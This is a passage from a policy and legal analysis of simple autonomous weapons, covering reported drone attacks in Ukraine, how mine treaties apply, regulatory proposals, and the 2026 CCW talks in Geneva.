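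Norway is now the only NATO member with a land border with Russia that remains in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said in April 2025 that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma and make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use the mines. Staying in is also less risky for Norway than it would be for Finland. Norway's border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long and lies in the thinly populated far north, and Norway has modern aircraft and missiles to defend it. Belarus has also stayed in, but as Russia's ally it does not expect a Russian invasion.

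## Which simple autonomous weapons exist today, and does mine law cover them?

Negotiators wrote the mine treaties for munitions that stay where someone puts them. Most of the simple autonomous weapons that armies now own or test can move, and some fire bullets instead of exploding. A few are mines in every legal sense, with better sensors. Mine law therefore covers some of these weapons more fully than others. The evidence that anyone has used them without a human choosing the target also varies by weapon.

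### What armies have, and how much computing it needs

A munition that homes on radar needs little computing. It circles over an area with a receiver and a stored list of signals, and dives at a transmitter whose signal matches one on the list. Israel's Harpy does this with electronics far weaker than a modern phone's. Israel has sold it to several countries, including China and India. The target profile is better than a mine's because few civilians operate an air-defence radar, although airports and merchant ships have radars too. A radar crew can also escape by switching off the signal that triggers the weapon, which is impossible for a person whose weight triggers a mine.

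Small drones that finish their attack after jamming cuts the radio link are far more common. The pilot selects a vehicle on a screen, the software follows its shape, and the drone flies the last stretch alone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that this had been the only large-scale use of machine vision in Russian and Ukrainian attack drones. Such a drone falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. But if smoke hides the vehicle for two seconds and the software then locks on to a similar one beside it, the software has selected the target.

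Recognising shapes takes more computing than matching a radar signal, but the hardware is cheap. Investigators in Ukraine have found Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a civilian module for robots and computer vision that costs a few hundred dollars, in several Russian drones. Ukrainian military intelligence announced on 12 August 2026 that it had also found one in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Markings on the module showed it was made in March 2025, well after Western governments had restricted such exports to Russia. A weapon carrying this module could run image recognition, but finding one in the wreckage doesn't show that the weapon selected its own targets.

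Both armies in Ukraine also land explosive drones beside supply roads and wait for traffic. Usually a pilot watches through the drone's camera, often over a fibre-optic cable that can't be jammed, and decides when to take off. This makes the drone similar to a Claymore mine fired on command. A version that attacked without a pilot would need only a motion sensor and the kind of software other drones already use, but it is better treated as a near prospect than as a documented weapon.

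Sentry guns have existed for longer. South Korea has tried armed sentry robots near the demilitarised zone, and Israel has mounted remote-controlled guns along the boundary with Gaza. In both cases a soldier is supposed to approve each shot. According to press reports, the Korean gun had an automatic mode, which would need to do little more than detect heat and movement, but there is no good evidence that South Korea has used it on anyone.

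Mines with several sensors are in use now. In Ukraine, Russia has scattered the seismic POM-3 and deployed the PTKM-1R, an anti-vehicle mine that detects an approaching vehicle by sound and launches a small munition to strike it from above. This kind of signal processing runs on very modest electronics. The POM-3's designers have published no test results to support their claim that it can distinguish soldiers from civilians.

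### The Ukrainian test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy disclosed a test from about two years earlier near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut. Ten drones flew to an area, cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked without human approval. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. The drones sent back no video, and the deaths are inferred from what human-piloted drones found when they checked the area afterwards. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, puts the toll at two or more combatants.

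The claim comes from one man in the arms business, who has an interest in showing that such drones work. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presented it as a manufacturer's assertion. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, officially fields no weapons of this kind, and prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. That prohibition is hard to reconcile with Meduza's account of the drones both armies use every day. The test is plausible, since it needed no technology that Ukraine lacked, but nobody outside the project has established that it happened as described.

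If the account is accurate, people chose only the area and the time, and the software selected everyone who was hit. A drone that attacks everything it detects discriminates no better than a pressure plate. Any protection for civilians came from the choice of a battlefield that most residents had left, and from batteries that would have run down long before anyone returned.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

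On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap drone that looks like a model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

The evidence is much better than for Bakhmut, although most of it comes from Ukraine. Ukrainian drone experts, officials and forensic investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas that had struck the city. According to Meduza, they found that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that about six had flown together without transmitting any radio signal. They also found unencrypted Jetson Orin modules inside, which held images of the terrain and code for recognising certain kinds of target.

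Some of this evidence doesn't show whether a person or the software chose the target. A missile flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either, and it could use stored images of the ground to navigate. The claim that the drone chose its own target depends mainly on the code, which the public knows only through the Ukrainian experts' description. New York Times reporters saw two of the wrecked drones and photographed the modules, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures which model they were, but this doesn't establish what the software did. The wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident. The Ukrainian account is probably right, because similar wreckage was found before the attack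 and several kinds of evidence agree.

Many headlines used the phrase "fully autonomous", which overstates what happened. According to The Insider, operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, and its software, trained to recognise propane tanks, looked for a target only on the final approach. The drone failed to get round a building and blew up before reaching the tanks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz rightly writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", but they also selected a petrol station in an inhabited city.

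Better recognition software would therefore not have saved these three people, since the software does not seem to have mistaken them for a target. If the drone had worked perfectly, it would have hit a propane tank at the same petrol station and might have killed more people. The lack of a pilot still mattered, because a pilot with a working video link could have steered round the building or seen the people and turned away. But the decision that people made before launch is the most open to legal challenge.

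Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports more broadly that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Bondar's narrower claim is safer. A UN panel reported in 2021 that autonomous drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, but it did not confirm any deaths. If mines count as autonomous weapons, the first deaths from such weapons came well before the First World War.

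### Testing each weapon against the definition of a mine

The table compares each weapon with the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. All of the weapons meet one further requirement, that they can injure or kill.

| Weapon | A munition? | Placed on or near the ground? | Exploded by a person's presence? | Designed for that? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-homing drone | Yes | No, it circles | No, a radar signal starts the attack | No |
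| Drone that finishes a pilot's attack | Yes | No | No, the pilot chose the target | No |
| Drone sent to find a type of object, as in Zaporizhzhia | Yes | No | No | No |
| Drone sent to find people, as reported near Bakhmut | Yes | No | Arguably | Yes |
| Drone that waits for people without a pilot | Yes, if the warhead is built in | Yes, while it waits | Disputed | Yes |
| Automatic sentry gun | No, it fires munitions | The gun is, its bullets are not | No, the gun fires but does not explode | No |
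| POM-3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PTKM-1R | Yes | Yes | Not if the sensors exclude people | No |

Only the POM-3 clearly meets every test. The reported Bakhmut drones come close, but nobody placed them anywhere, so a party to the treaty could buy the same drones without breaching it.

The treaty bans mines on a path but not a sentry gun that shoots anyone who walks there. This is the oddest result, because the victims would be the same and no human chooses them in either case. There are humanitarian reasons to prefer the gun, since it is easier to remove after the war, cannot lie forgotten under a field, and stops working without ammunition or power. But these advantages do not protect a farmer who uses the path while the gun is on.

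### The drone that waits

Suppose an army builds a small drone with a warhead. It flies to a road, lands in the grass and switches off its motors but leaves its camera on. Nobody watches after it lands. When the software classifies something as a person, the drone takes off, flies 100 metres and explodes on impact.

The drone is a munition, because the warhead is part of it and the attack destroys both. If the drone dropped a grenade and flew home, it would be a carrier and the grenade would be the munition, but nobody would have placed the grenade on the ground. A manufacturer could therefore keep a drone outside the definition by making it reusable.

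The drone is plainly on the ground while it waits, but the test in the 1997 treaty is whether it is designed to be placed there. The engineers of a drone with a waiting mode must have meant it to wait somewhere, so a government would be making a poor argument if it said that it designed the drone to fly. An ordinary attack drone that soldiers modify for ambushes is also covered if governments apply their Oslo understanding on adapted devices.

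The words "exploded by" are the hardest to apply. On a narrow reading, the person's presence only launches the drone, which explodes later and somewhere else, after a flight that the software controls. On this reading, the drone is a missile awaiting launch while it lies still, and once it takes off it is no longer placed on the ground. It therefore never meets all the elements of the definition at the same time.

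Older weapons count against this reading. Bounding mines jump about a metre into the air before they explode, and armies have always called them mines. The German PARM fires its warhead across a road. At sea, the American CAPTOR lay moored until a submarine approached, then released a homing torpedo, and the US Navy classed it as a mine. In each case the victim's presence starts a sequence that ends in an explosion elsewhere, with no human decision in between. The definition does not require the explosion to be immediate or to happen where the mine lay. It also refers to "a person", not the same person throughout, so the definition would still cover the drone if one person triggered it and it struck another.

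The older examples don't settle how far a munition can travel to its target and still be a mine, and the treaty gives no figure. If a munition can jump one metre or be launched 100 metres and still be a mine, a drone that flies five kilometres to a person detected by a separate sensor might also qualify, although few lawyers would call it one. A sensible test is whether the munition waits for people to come to it or goes out to search for them. By that test, the drone in the grass is a mine and the Bakhmut drones are not.

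Whether a weapon was designed to target people is easier to establish, because its software has to contain a category for them. A drone trained only on trucks would be an anti-vehicle weapon, and legal under the 1997 treaty if it reliably ignored pedestrians. A drone trained on motorcycles would be harder to classify. Motorcycles are vehicles, and soldiers in Ukraine often ride them, but the images in which a camera recognises one will usually include a rider.

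On the better reading, then, parties to the Mine Ban Treaty may not make, keep or use the drone that waits for people. The same applies to a drone that normally has a pilot but attacks on its own when the link fails, as with the override in the American Spider system. A government that disagreed could still make a respectable argument from the treaty's text.

For states outside the ban, the 1996 protocol matters more, and it binds both Russia and Ukraine. If the drone is an anti-personnel mine, it must meet the protocol's requirements for detectability and active life. A drone whose battery dies within days would easily meet the 120-day limit, but it would fail the self-destruction standard because a dead battery does not make it explode.

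Even if a state successfully argues that its drone is not a mine, the drone may still count as a booby-trap, since walking down a road is an apparently safe act in most places. The protocol's definition of a booby-trap does not depend on where the device is placed or how it kills. A drone disguised as wreckage would fit the definition well. One lying in plain view would fit less well, since people near the front have learned that drones are dangerous. But the protocol restricts booby-traps far less than the 1997 treaty restricts mines, so classifying the drone as a booby-trap would require precautions, records and clearance, but would not ban it.

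There is also a practical reason not to exempt the drone from mine law on a technicality. A pressure plate 10 centimetres across covers less than a hundredth of a square metre, and most people who use a mined path don't step on it. A camera that recognises people up to 100 metres away in every direction covers about 31,400 square metres, roughly four million times as much. Like a mine, a drone kills only about once, but its victim is very likely to be the first person who comes along.

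### Rules on autonomous weapons that leave mines out

The US directive on autonomy in weapons has the opposite gap, because it does not cover mines. The original version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), excluded them, and the January 2023 text does so with the single word "Mines". The White House ordered an update in June 2026, but it was still pending in late July, when Just Security urged the Pentagon to tighten the definitions.

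The exclusion exempts mines from limits on how a weapon operates, as well as from testing and approval requirements. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get new input from an operator. It must also pass realistic tests against an enemy who tries to fool it, and senior officials must approve it again after a substantial change to its software or intended targets. A long-lived mine could not meet the time and area requirement, and few mines could get new input from an operator.

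Excluding mines from the directive made some sense in 2012, because a separate presidential policy covered anti-personnel mines and a treaty, the 1996 protocol, covered mines in general. In December 2025 Hegseth cancelled the rules that implemented Biden's mine policy. The protocol remains, but it sets few requirements for anti-vehicle mines. An American anti-vehicle mine with machine-learned image recognition would therefore be exempt from the directive's tests and senior review because it is a mine, and from most of the protocol's design standards because it is meant for vehicles. The Pentagon's ordinary legal review of new weapons would still apply.

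The directive does not exclude sentry guns. It waives senior review for supervised weapons that defend a base, but only if their targets are "materiel", such as incoming missiles. A gun that fired at people on its own would need senior approval. The United States therefore applies a stricter procedure to such a gun than to a mine.

It is less clear whether the CCW's work on autonomous weapons covers mines. Its expert group on these weapons produced a text in 2026 for member states to consider that November. Earlier drafts described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention, which would cover many mines unless governments added an exclusion. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who wants a treaty and criticises the gaps in the 2026 text, writes in an opinion article that the text deals with human control before and during deployment. The article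 mentions no exclusion for mines, but it could easily have left one out, so this is weak evidence that the text covers them.

### What falls between

Rules on autonomous weapons can exclude mines without harm if mine law governs every weapon they exclude. Problems arise when both sets of rules use the word "mine" without a shared definition. The owner of a drone that waits for its target could call it a mine to avoid the rules on autonomous weapons, then avoid the Mine Ban Treaty by arguing that it is not a mine because it flies. Limiting the exclusion to weapons that the 1996 protocol already covers would make this harder, because an owner who relied on the exclusion would have to accept the protocol's duties. The American directive excludes mines without this condition.

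The duties most likely to disappear are those that begin after the weapon is in place, such as records, warnings and clearance. Castellanos-Jankiewicz complains that once jamming cuts the link to a drone, a court can examine only the choices made before launch. Mines have always had this problem, so the negotiators of 1996 imposed duties both when mines are laid and afterwards. Draft rules that focus on an operator's control are less useful when there is no operator.

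Another CCW agreement, the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, partly fills this gap. It requires parties to record and clear munitions that failed to explode, and several of the drones launched at Zaporizhzhia did fail and were left largely intact. But the protocol excludes mines, and it defines unexploded ordnance as munitions that should have exploded but did not. A drone still waiting in the grass for a target has not failed, so it falls outside that definition. If its owner successfully argues that it isn't a mine or a booby-trap either, no treaty clearly obliges anyone to record where it landed or return to remove it.

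## Should simple autonomous weapons be banned, limited by design, or both?

The 1996 protocol limited the design and use of landmines, and the 1997 treaty banned the anti-personnel kind. Each has supporters as a model for an agreement on autonomous weapons, and some propose combining them. Other governments want no new treaty because they think the general law of war is enough. In November 2026 the CCW's members failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, which the ICRC (2026) regretted.

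Most of the proposals would forbid the attack in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, where a drone searching for propane tanks killed three people. They differ on whether to forbid attacks like the reported test near Bakhmut, where drones searched for people to attack on a battlefield that most residents had left.

### Ban weapons that target people

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. Peter Maurer, then its president, justified the ban on ethical grounds and by the need to protect civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight. *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December 2026, repeated the call.

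With mines and other weapons, states have often protected people more strictly than objects. For example, they have banned lasers that blind and bullets that explode inside the body. The ICRC notes that armies kept developing anti-vehicle mines, lasers for use against equipment and explosive armour-piercing shells, so a ban on targeting people need not stop work on the underlying technology.

The legal argument is that a person's status can change within seconds. A tank remains a military objective throughout the battle, but a soldier who surrenders or is wounded becomes protected. No gesture universally means surrender. Some states, including Belgium and France, treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A sensor may also have difficulty distinguishing a soldier laying down a rifle from one about to raise it. Software that recognised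 uniforms perfectly would not solve this problem, because soldiers still wear their uniforms after surrendering.

Human soldiers make the same mistakes, so this argument alone doesn't rule out a future machine that makes fewer. In Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), Maya Brehm argues that killing by sensor profile is wrong even when the victim is a lawful target, because nobody considers that particular person or can choose to spare them. Better software could not answer this objection. The history of mines gives it only limited support. The 1997 treaty would ban even a mine that could tell soldiers from civilians, but its negotiators doubted that any such mine existed, so they never had to decide whether they objected to how mines select their victims or only to the resulting harm to civilians.

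Human Rights Watch would go further than a ban on targeting people. Docherty wants to prohibit all weapons that lack meaningful human control, and cites chemical and biological weapons as precedents alongside mines, since whoever releases a gas or a germ cannot control where it spreads. The comparison is loose, because engineers can limit a drone to a set area and time, which nobody can do with a germ. Just before the November conference, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that inaction would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

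A ban on targeting people would cover the Bakhmut drones but not the one in Zaporizhzhia, whose intended target was an object. Article 36 therefore considers such a ban necessary but insufficient, and criticises a 2019 German army paper for presenting one as sufficient. The paper concerned weapons "primarily" intended for use against people. The negotiators of the mine ban had deleted "primarily" from their own definition because it looked like a loophole.

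### Permit them within limits

Lewis (2015), in *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, took the 1996 protocol as the better model. The protocol regulates the commander's decision to lay a mine because no human acts after that. It presumes that homes and schools are not military objectives, and it does not let an army treat several separate targets in a town as one. Lewis proposed similar rules for autonomous weapons, which would depend on:

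- the weapon, including its sensors and its ability to judge what people intend
- the surroundings, above all how many civilians are there
- the enemy, who may wear uniforms or blend in with civilians
- how far an operator can still supervise the weapon, cancel an attack or shut it down.

A weapon in a busy town needs far more judgement than a robotic submarine in an empty sea. Lewis suggested that using autonomous weapons in densely populated areas might have to be illegal until the technology improved. A commander who knowingly sent a weapon with weak software into a city would face punishment, like one who recklessly shelled it.

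Lewis wanted rules because general principles leave commanders unsure what they may do. But a list of factors to weigh leaves much of the same uncertainty. Near Bakhmut, the small number of civilians would count in favour of the attack, while software that attacked everyone and the lack of an operator would count against it, and the list doesn't settle which matters more. The 1996 protocol is clearest where it gives numbers, such as 8 grams of iron or 30 days. Lewis suggested minimum technical standards for sensors, computing and shut-off but proposed no figures.

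The practical argument for limits is that powerful states might accept them. The United States, Russia, China and India all stayed out of the mine ban but joined the protocol. Lewis wrote that states outside the ban had generally complied with the protocol, and that partial compliance is better than a ban they refuse to sign. Compliance is harder to establish than membership, however. Russia has used anti-personnel mines widely in Ukraine, and the protocol gives nobody the right to check whether those mines meet its standards. Lewis also conceded that a ban can strengthen weaker rules that exist alongside it. The long pause in the mine trade is consistent with that, since it included states that never joined the ban.

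Lewis's prediction that armies would build autonomous weapons they could track and switch off remotely has held up poorly. Lewis saw this ability as a major difference from mines. The Bakhmut drones reportedly cut their communications, and investigators found no antennas for contact with an operator on the Zaporizhzhia drones. Armies most want autonomy where jamming breaks the radio link, and the same jamming stops a remote off-switch from working.

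### Ban some and limit the rest

The ICRC combines the two approaches. Besides weapons that target people, it would ban unpredictable ones, whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow the remaining autonomous weapons only under these conditions:

- They attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.
- The treaty limits how long they operate, over what area and how many strikes they make.
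- No civilians or civilian objects are present.
- As far as feasible, a person supervises them and can switch them off in time. Otherwise they need an effective way to destroy or neutralise themselves.

The words "by nature" exclude many targets. An ordinary truck is a military objective only while soldiers are using it, and a drone that targets that model of truck could hit a family fleeing in an identical one. Both this condition and the one about civilians would have forbidden the attack in Zaporizhzhia, the first because a petrol station's propane tanks are not military by nature. The "by nature" condition would also forbid hunting for motorcycles, which soldiers in Ukraine often ride, so armies would probably resist it.

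Owuamanam's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) also calls for a ban on weapons that target people and strict limits on the rest. Owuamanam expects people who can neither make such weapons nor defend themselves against them to suffer most. In early 2026, some participants in the CCW talks asked for an explicit ban on targeting people, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. But in August, the Stop Killer Robots campaign paper *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) criticized states for still not addressing the issue.

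In *Navigating the Minefield*, a paper for the US Army War College, Bell (2025) proposes tighter controls for weapons with more autonomy. When communications fail, Bell would permit only limited responses under strict conditions programmed in advance. This addresses the jamming problem, but Bell's main test is how autonomous the weapon is, whereas the ICRC's proposal depends first on what the weapon attacks.

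Mine law already combines the two approaches, banning anti-personnel mines and limiting anti-vehicle ones. But the limits on anti-vehicle mines stayed weak, and governments argued for years about sensitive fuses without agreeing on new rules. If a treaty banned drones from hunting people and left the limits on other drones for later, those limits could also end up weak.

### Rely on existing law

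Reuters (2026) reported in March that states including Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules because they think existing law suffices. Existing law does apply to autonomous weapons. If the reported facts are correct, the attack in Zaporizhzhia probably violated the rules on distinction and precautions. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Tim McFarland, who finds no rule in the law of war that necessarily excludes "a degree of reliance on machines". His finding leaves open how much reliance is too much.

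States also disagree about what the existing rules require. Some think an army should judge an attack's military advantage across the whole operation, not strike by strike. An army that launched a thousand drones could then justify the harm from one drone by the benefit of all thousand. The ICRC accepts this reasoning only for strikes that belong together, such as attacks on the radars of a single air-defence system. National legal reviews of new weapons don't settle the disagreement, because each government applies its own reading of the law.

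The history of mines is evidence against relying on general rules alone. General rules protecting civilians were already in force in the early 1990s, when armies and militias were laying millions of mines. But the specific limits on mines agreed in 1980 were also in force by then and did little better, which shows that weak rules fail whether they are general or specific.

### How far the comparison with mines holds

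The argument for copying the mine ban depends on four claims about mines: no human controls when they kill, they cannot discriminate, they keep killing after the war, and armies can manage without them. Not all of these claims are true of, for example, a cheap drone that flies to an area of a few square kilometres, searches for people for half an hour without a radio link, and dives at the first person its software selects.

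The first claim is true of the drone, but less so than of a mine. Nobody can call off the drone's attack once it has left, but its user chooses both the area and the half-hour in which it operates, and can look at fresh images of the place just before launch. Someone laying a mine has to guess who will be there next month or next year.

Lewis argues that the commander who launches the weapon remains responsible for it. Researchers at GIGA, a German institute for international studies, object that no single commander can answer for everyone involved in such a weapon. Their objection is stronger for the drone than for a mine, because a commander knows what will set off a pressure plate but may be unable to foresee a classifier's mistake.

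The drone's ability to discriminate depends on the model. It can probably tell a person from a cow and may sometimes recognise a uniform, while a pressure plate can do neither. There is no good evidence that any such drone can reliably recognise surrender. The claim is therefore uncertain for civilians, but it holds for soldiers who are protected because they are wounded or have surrendered.

A drone does not keep killing after the war, because its battery soon runs out. Lewis gives this as one of several reasons not to copy the mine ban. But drones that fail to explode remain dangerous to handle, and a drone that lands and waits is much more like a mine. An army can also keep an area dangerous by sending new drones every day, but that danger depends on repeated human decisions and mostly ends when the launches stop. A campaign against such drones would therefore lack some of the most persuasive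 evidence against mines, the injuries to farmers and children years after the fighting.

The claim about military value applies least to drones. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* lists the attractions of autonomy as including the ability to operate without a constant link and greater reach, persistence and speed. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, agrees that autonomy's military value is hard to give up, but concludes that the strategic and ethical risks of leaving it unregulated outweigh that value. Lewis cites an earlier article by Docherty, which argued that bans gain momentum when a weapon's military usefulness is declining and its humanitarian harm is clear. Autonomous drones are becoming more useful, and their publicly documented harm is still small.

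However, much of the military value of autonomous weapons comes from attacking vehicles, radars and other equipment. The ICRC says that armies typically use them against such objects today, so armies would lose little from a ban on using them against people. A pilot can already attack soldiers with a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam. With autonomous drones, one person could launch hundreds, and armies will find this ability harder to give up once they depend on it.

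The ICRC's best precedents for acting early are the 1868 ban on certain exploding bullets and the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before the weapons were in use. Lewis objects that many banned weapons had little military value. Fragments that X-rays cannot detect, for instance, mainly made wounds harder to treat.

The mine ban is therefore only a partial precedent for banning the half-hour drone. The ban was possible in large part because mines persist and have low military value, and neither is true of the drone. The need to protect people who surrender is the better argument for banning the drone, and it does not depend on the comparison with mines.

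### How much does a short life help?

Suppose that civilians come within a weapon's reach at random, at an average rate of *r* a day, and that the weapon is active for *t* days. The chance that it meets at least one civilian is

1 − exp(−*rt*),

where exp is the exponential function. The invented figures below compare a mine on a quiet path with the half-hour drone, which searches a much larger area and so meets far more people per day.

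| Weapon | Civilians within reach per day | Time active | Civilians struck, of those met | Chance of striking one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | 0.01 | 30 days | All | 26% |
| Mine, never cleared | 0.01 | 1 year | All | 97% |
| Drone | 10 | 30 minutes | All | 19% |
| Drone with better software | 10 | 30 minutes | 1 in 10 | 2% |

The first drone is active for less than a thousandth as long as the 30-day mine, but it is almost three-quarters as likely to strike a civilian because its larger area cancels most of the benefit of its shorter active time. Better software greatly reduces that chance, to about 2 per cent.

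If an army launched a thousand of the better drones, each over a similar area of its own, they would strike about 21 civilians on average. A thousand of the mines would strike about 260 over 30 days, so each drone is much safer than each mine. But an army supplied by a large factory might launch a thousand drones every day. If the civilians stayed where they were, the drones would strike about 620 of them in 30 days, more than twice as many as the mines.

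In reality many civilians would flee, and soldiers would use up some of the weapons first. On the other hand, families travel together, so one strike could kill several people. The example shows only how the factors combine. When the chance for each weapon is small, the expected number of civilian strikes is roughly

*N* × *r* × *t* × *q*,

where *N* is the number of weapons and *q* is the chance that a weapon strikes a civilian it meets.

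The 1996 standards for self-destruction and self-deactivation limit *t*, and the protocol sets no ceiling on *N*. Applying those standards to drones would therefore regulate the factor on which drones already do well. The ICRC's conditions suit drones better because they cover all four factors. They limit how long the weapons operate and how many strikes they make, reduce *r* by keeping the weapons away from civilians, and reduce *q* by restricting the targets.

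Trying to keep civilians and weapons apart could leave civilians who stay in the area less protected. Article 36 warns that once an army declares a danger zone, people who remain there may have to show that they are not targets, although the law requires the attacker to establish that they are. Someone too old or ill to leave would still be a civilian but might no longer be presumed to be one.

The formula also leaves out soldiers who are protected from attack. A thousand drones sent against an infantry unit might hit no civilians but still strike soldiers already lying wounded. The ICRC argues that using such weapons at scale could amount to denying quarter, the forbidden practice of fighting so that nobody survives. Limits on time, area or distance from civilians cannot solve that problem, so they need to accompany a ban on targeting people rather than replace it.

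### Should the rule depend on intelligence?

Since better software can lower *q*, a treaty might exempt weapons that discriminate well. Australia proposed a similar exemption for mines in 1997, but the proposal failed. The 2008 cluster munitions treaty exempts some sensor-guided weapons based on their design, without requiring proof of how they perform.

Developers can benefit from such an exemption by claiming that a weapon can tell civilians from combatants, whether or not it can. The designers of Russia's POM-3 mine, for example, published no tests to support their claim that its sensor can do this. The advocacy group Article 36 uses the phrase "imaginary techno-fixes" for promises that some future system will solve the problem.

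A treaty that rewarded performance would have to set a maximum error rate, specify the test conditions and require new tests whenever the software changed. The maximum matters because if the better drones in the example struck three in ten of the civilians they met instead of one in ten, a thousand of them would strike about 61 people instead of 21. A rule that considered the quality of a weapon's camera, as Lewis suggests, would be easier to apply, but a weapon with a good camera can still misidentify targets.

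In an August advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) adds that the most technologically sophisticated wars of recent years have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This shows that advanced technology does not guarantee careful use, but it is weak evidence about any particular weapon, because nobody knows how the same wars would have gone with cruder weapons.

A weapon that uses machine learning might spare more civilians than a pressure plate but fail in ways that nobody foresaw. The ICRC says such weapons are likely to fall under the ban it proposes on unpredictable ones. That category is too broad, since it could include almost any drone with an image classifier. The ICRC's reasoning is most convincing for systems that keep learning after launch and for swarms whose behaviour emerges from many interactions. Engineers can test a fixed classifier thousands of times and estimate how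 often it errs, although an enemy may still be able to fool it.

Software that better distinguishes military targets from civilians should still affect which permitted weapon a commander uses, but it would not make a prohibited weapon lawful. The ICRC argues that the duty to take precautions may require an army to choose a weapon that allows rapid intervention over one that does not. The same reasoning favours the more discriminating of two lawful weapons.

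Writing a treaty only for simple triggers would be the opposite mistake. If it covered only fixed thresholds, signal matches and basic image classifiers, a manufacturer could avoid it by adding software that reasoned about the scene. Similarly, the wording of the 1907 convention did not cover the influence mines that came later.

A definition based on function avoids this. The December 2025 draft of the CCW expert group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This wording easily covers advanced AI but may cover the crudest weapons less well, because the owner of a tripwire device could argue, as Sauer does, that a tripwire selects nothing. The ICRC's reference to sensors and target profiles covers both kinds of weapon.

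Neither definition covers AI that recommends targets to a person. JURIST describes the American system Maven, which a senior manager at its maker, Palantir, called "instrumental" to the US war effort in Iran. The ICRC's paper on autonomous weapons explicitly excludes such decision-support tools. An officer who spends only a few seconds approving each of a computer's suggestions may know little more about the target than a soldier who fires a Claymore because a light has come on. The 1997 mine ban is a poor model for governing these tools because it exempts any charge that a person fires.

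## How could rules for simple autonomous weapons be negotiated and verified?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW since 2014. In November 2026 its 128 parties met in Geneva for the review conference they hold every five years, where they had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty.

### What happened in Geneva

A large majority wanted binding rules, but counts of supporters differ because they measure different things. By August, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries that had at some point backed a binding instrument. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 that had said they were ready to negotiate from the text the CCW's expert group was drafting, up from 42 a year earlier. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on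 autonomous weapons*.

The largest figure for support comes from a UN General Assembly committee, which voted 163 to 5 on 29 October to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China was among nine that abstained. The vote is weaker evidence of support for a treaty, because the resolution called for "an instrument", which could also mean a non-binding text.

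Several governments had proposed mandates for the next round of talks. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, offered a compromise, which Løvold described in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The outcome kept Schialer's 2028 deadline but not his proposed protocol, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an account of the conference documents by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

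| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

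The United States argued in a paper of 4 November that states could revise a non-binding text more easily than a treaty as technology changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Breaking Defense (2023) had already reported American fears that a treaty would hinder legitimate uses of the technology in the countries that obeyed it.

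Russia's reasons are harder to establish. According to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, after diplomats had predicted that it would object to letting observers such as the European Union speak. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Reaching Critical Will had already described states using similar procedural arguments to prevent debate at earlier CCW meetings.

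The wording of the mandate weakened over the last two days, as Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recounts:

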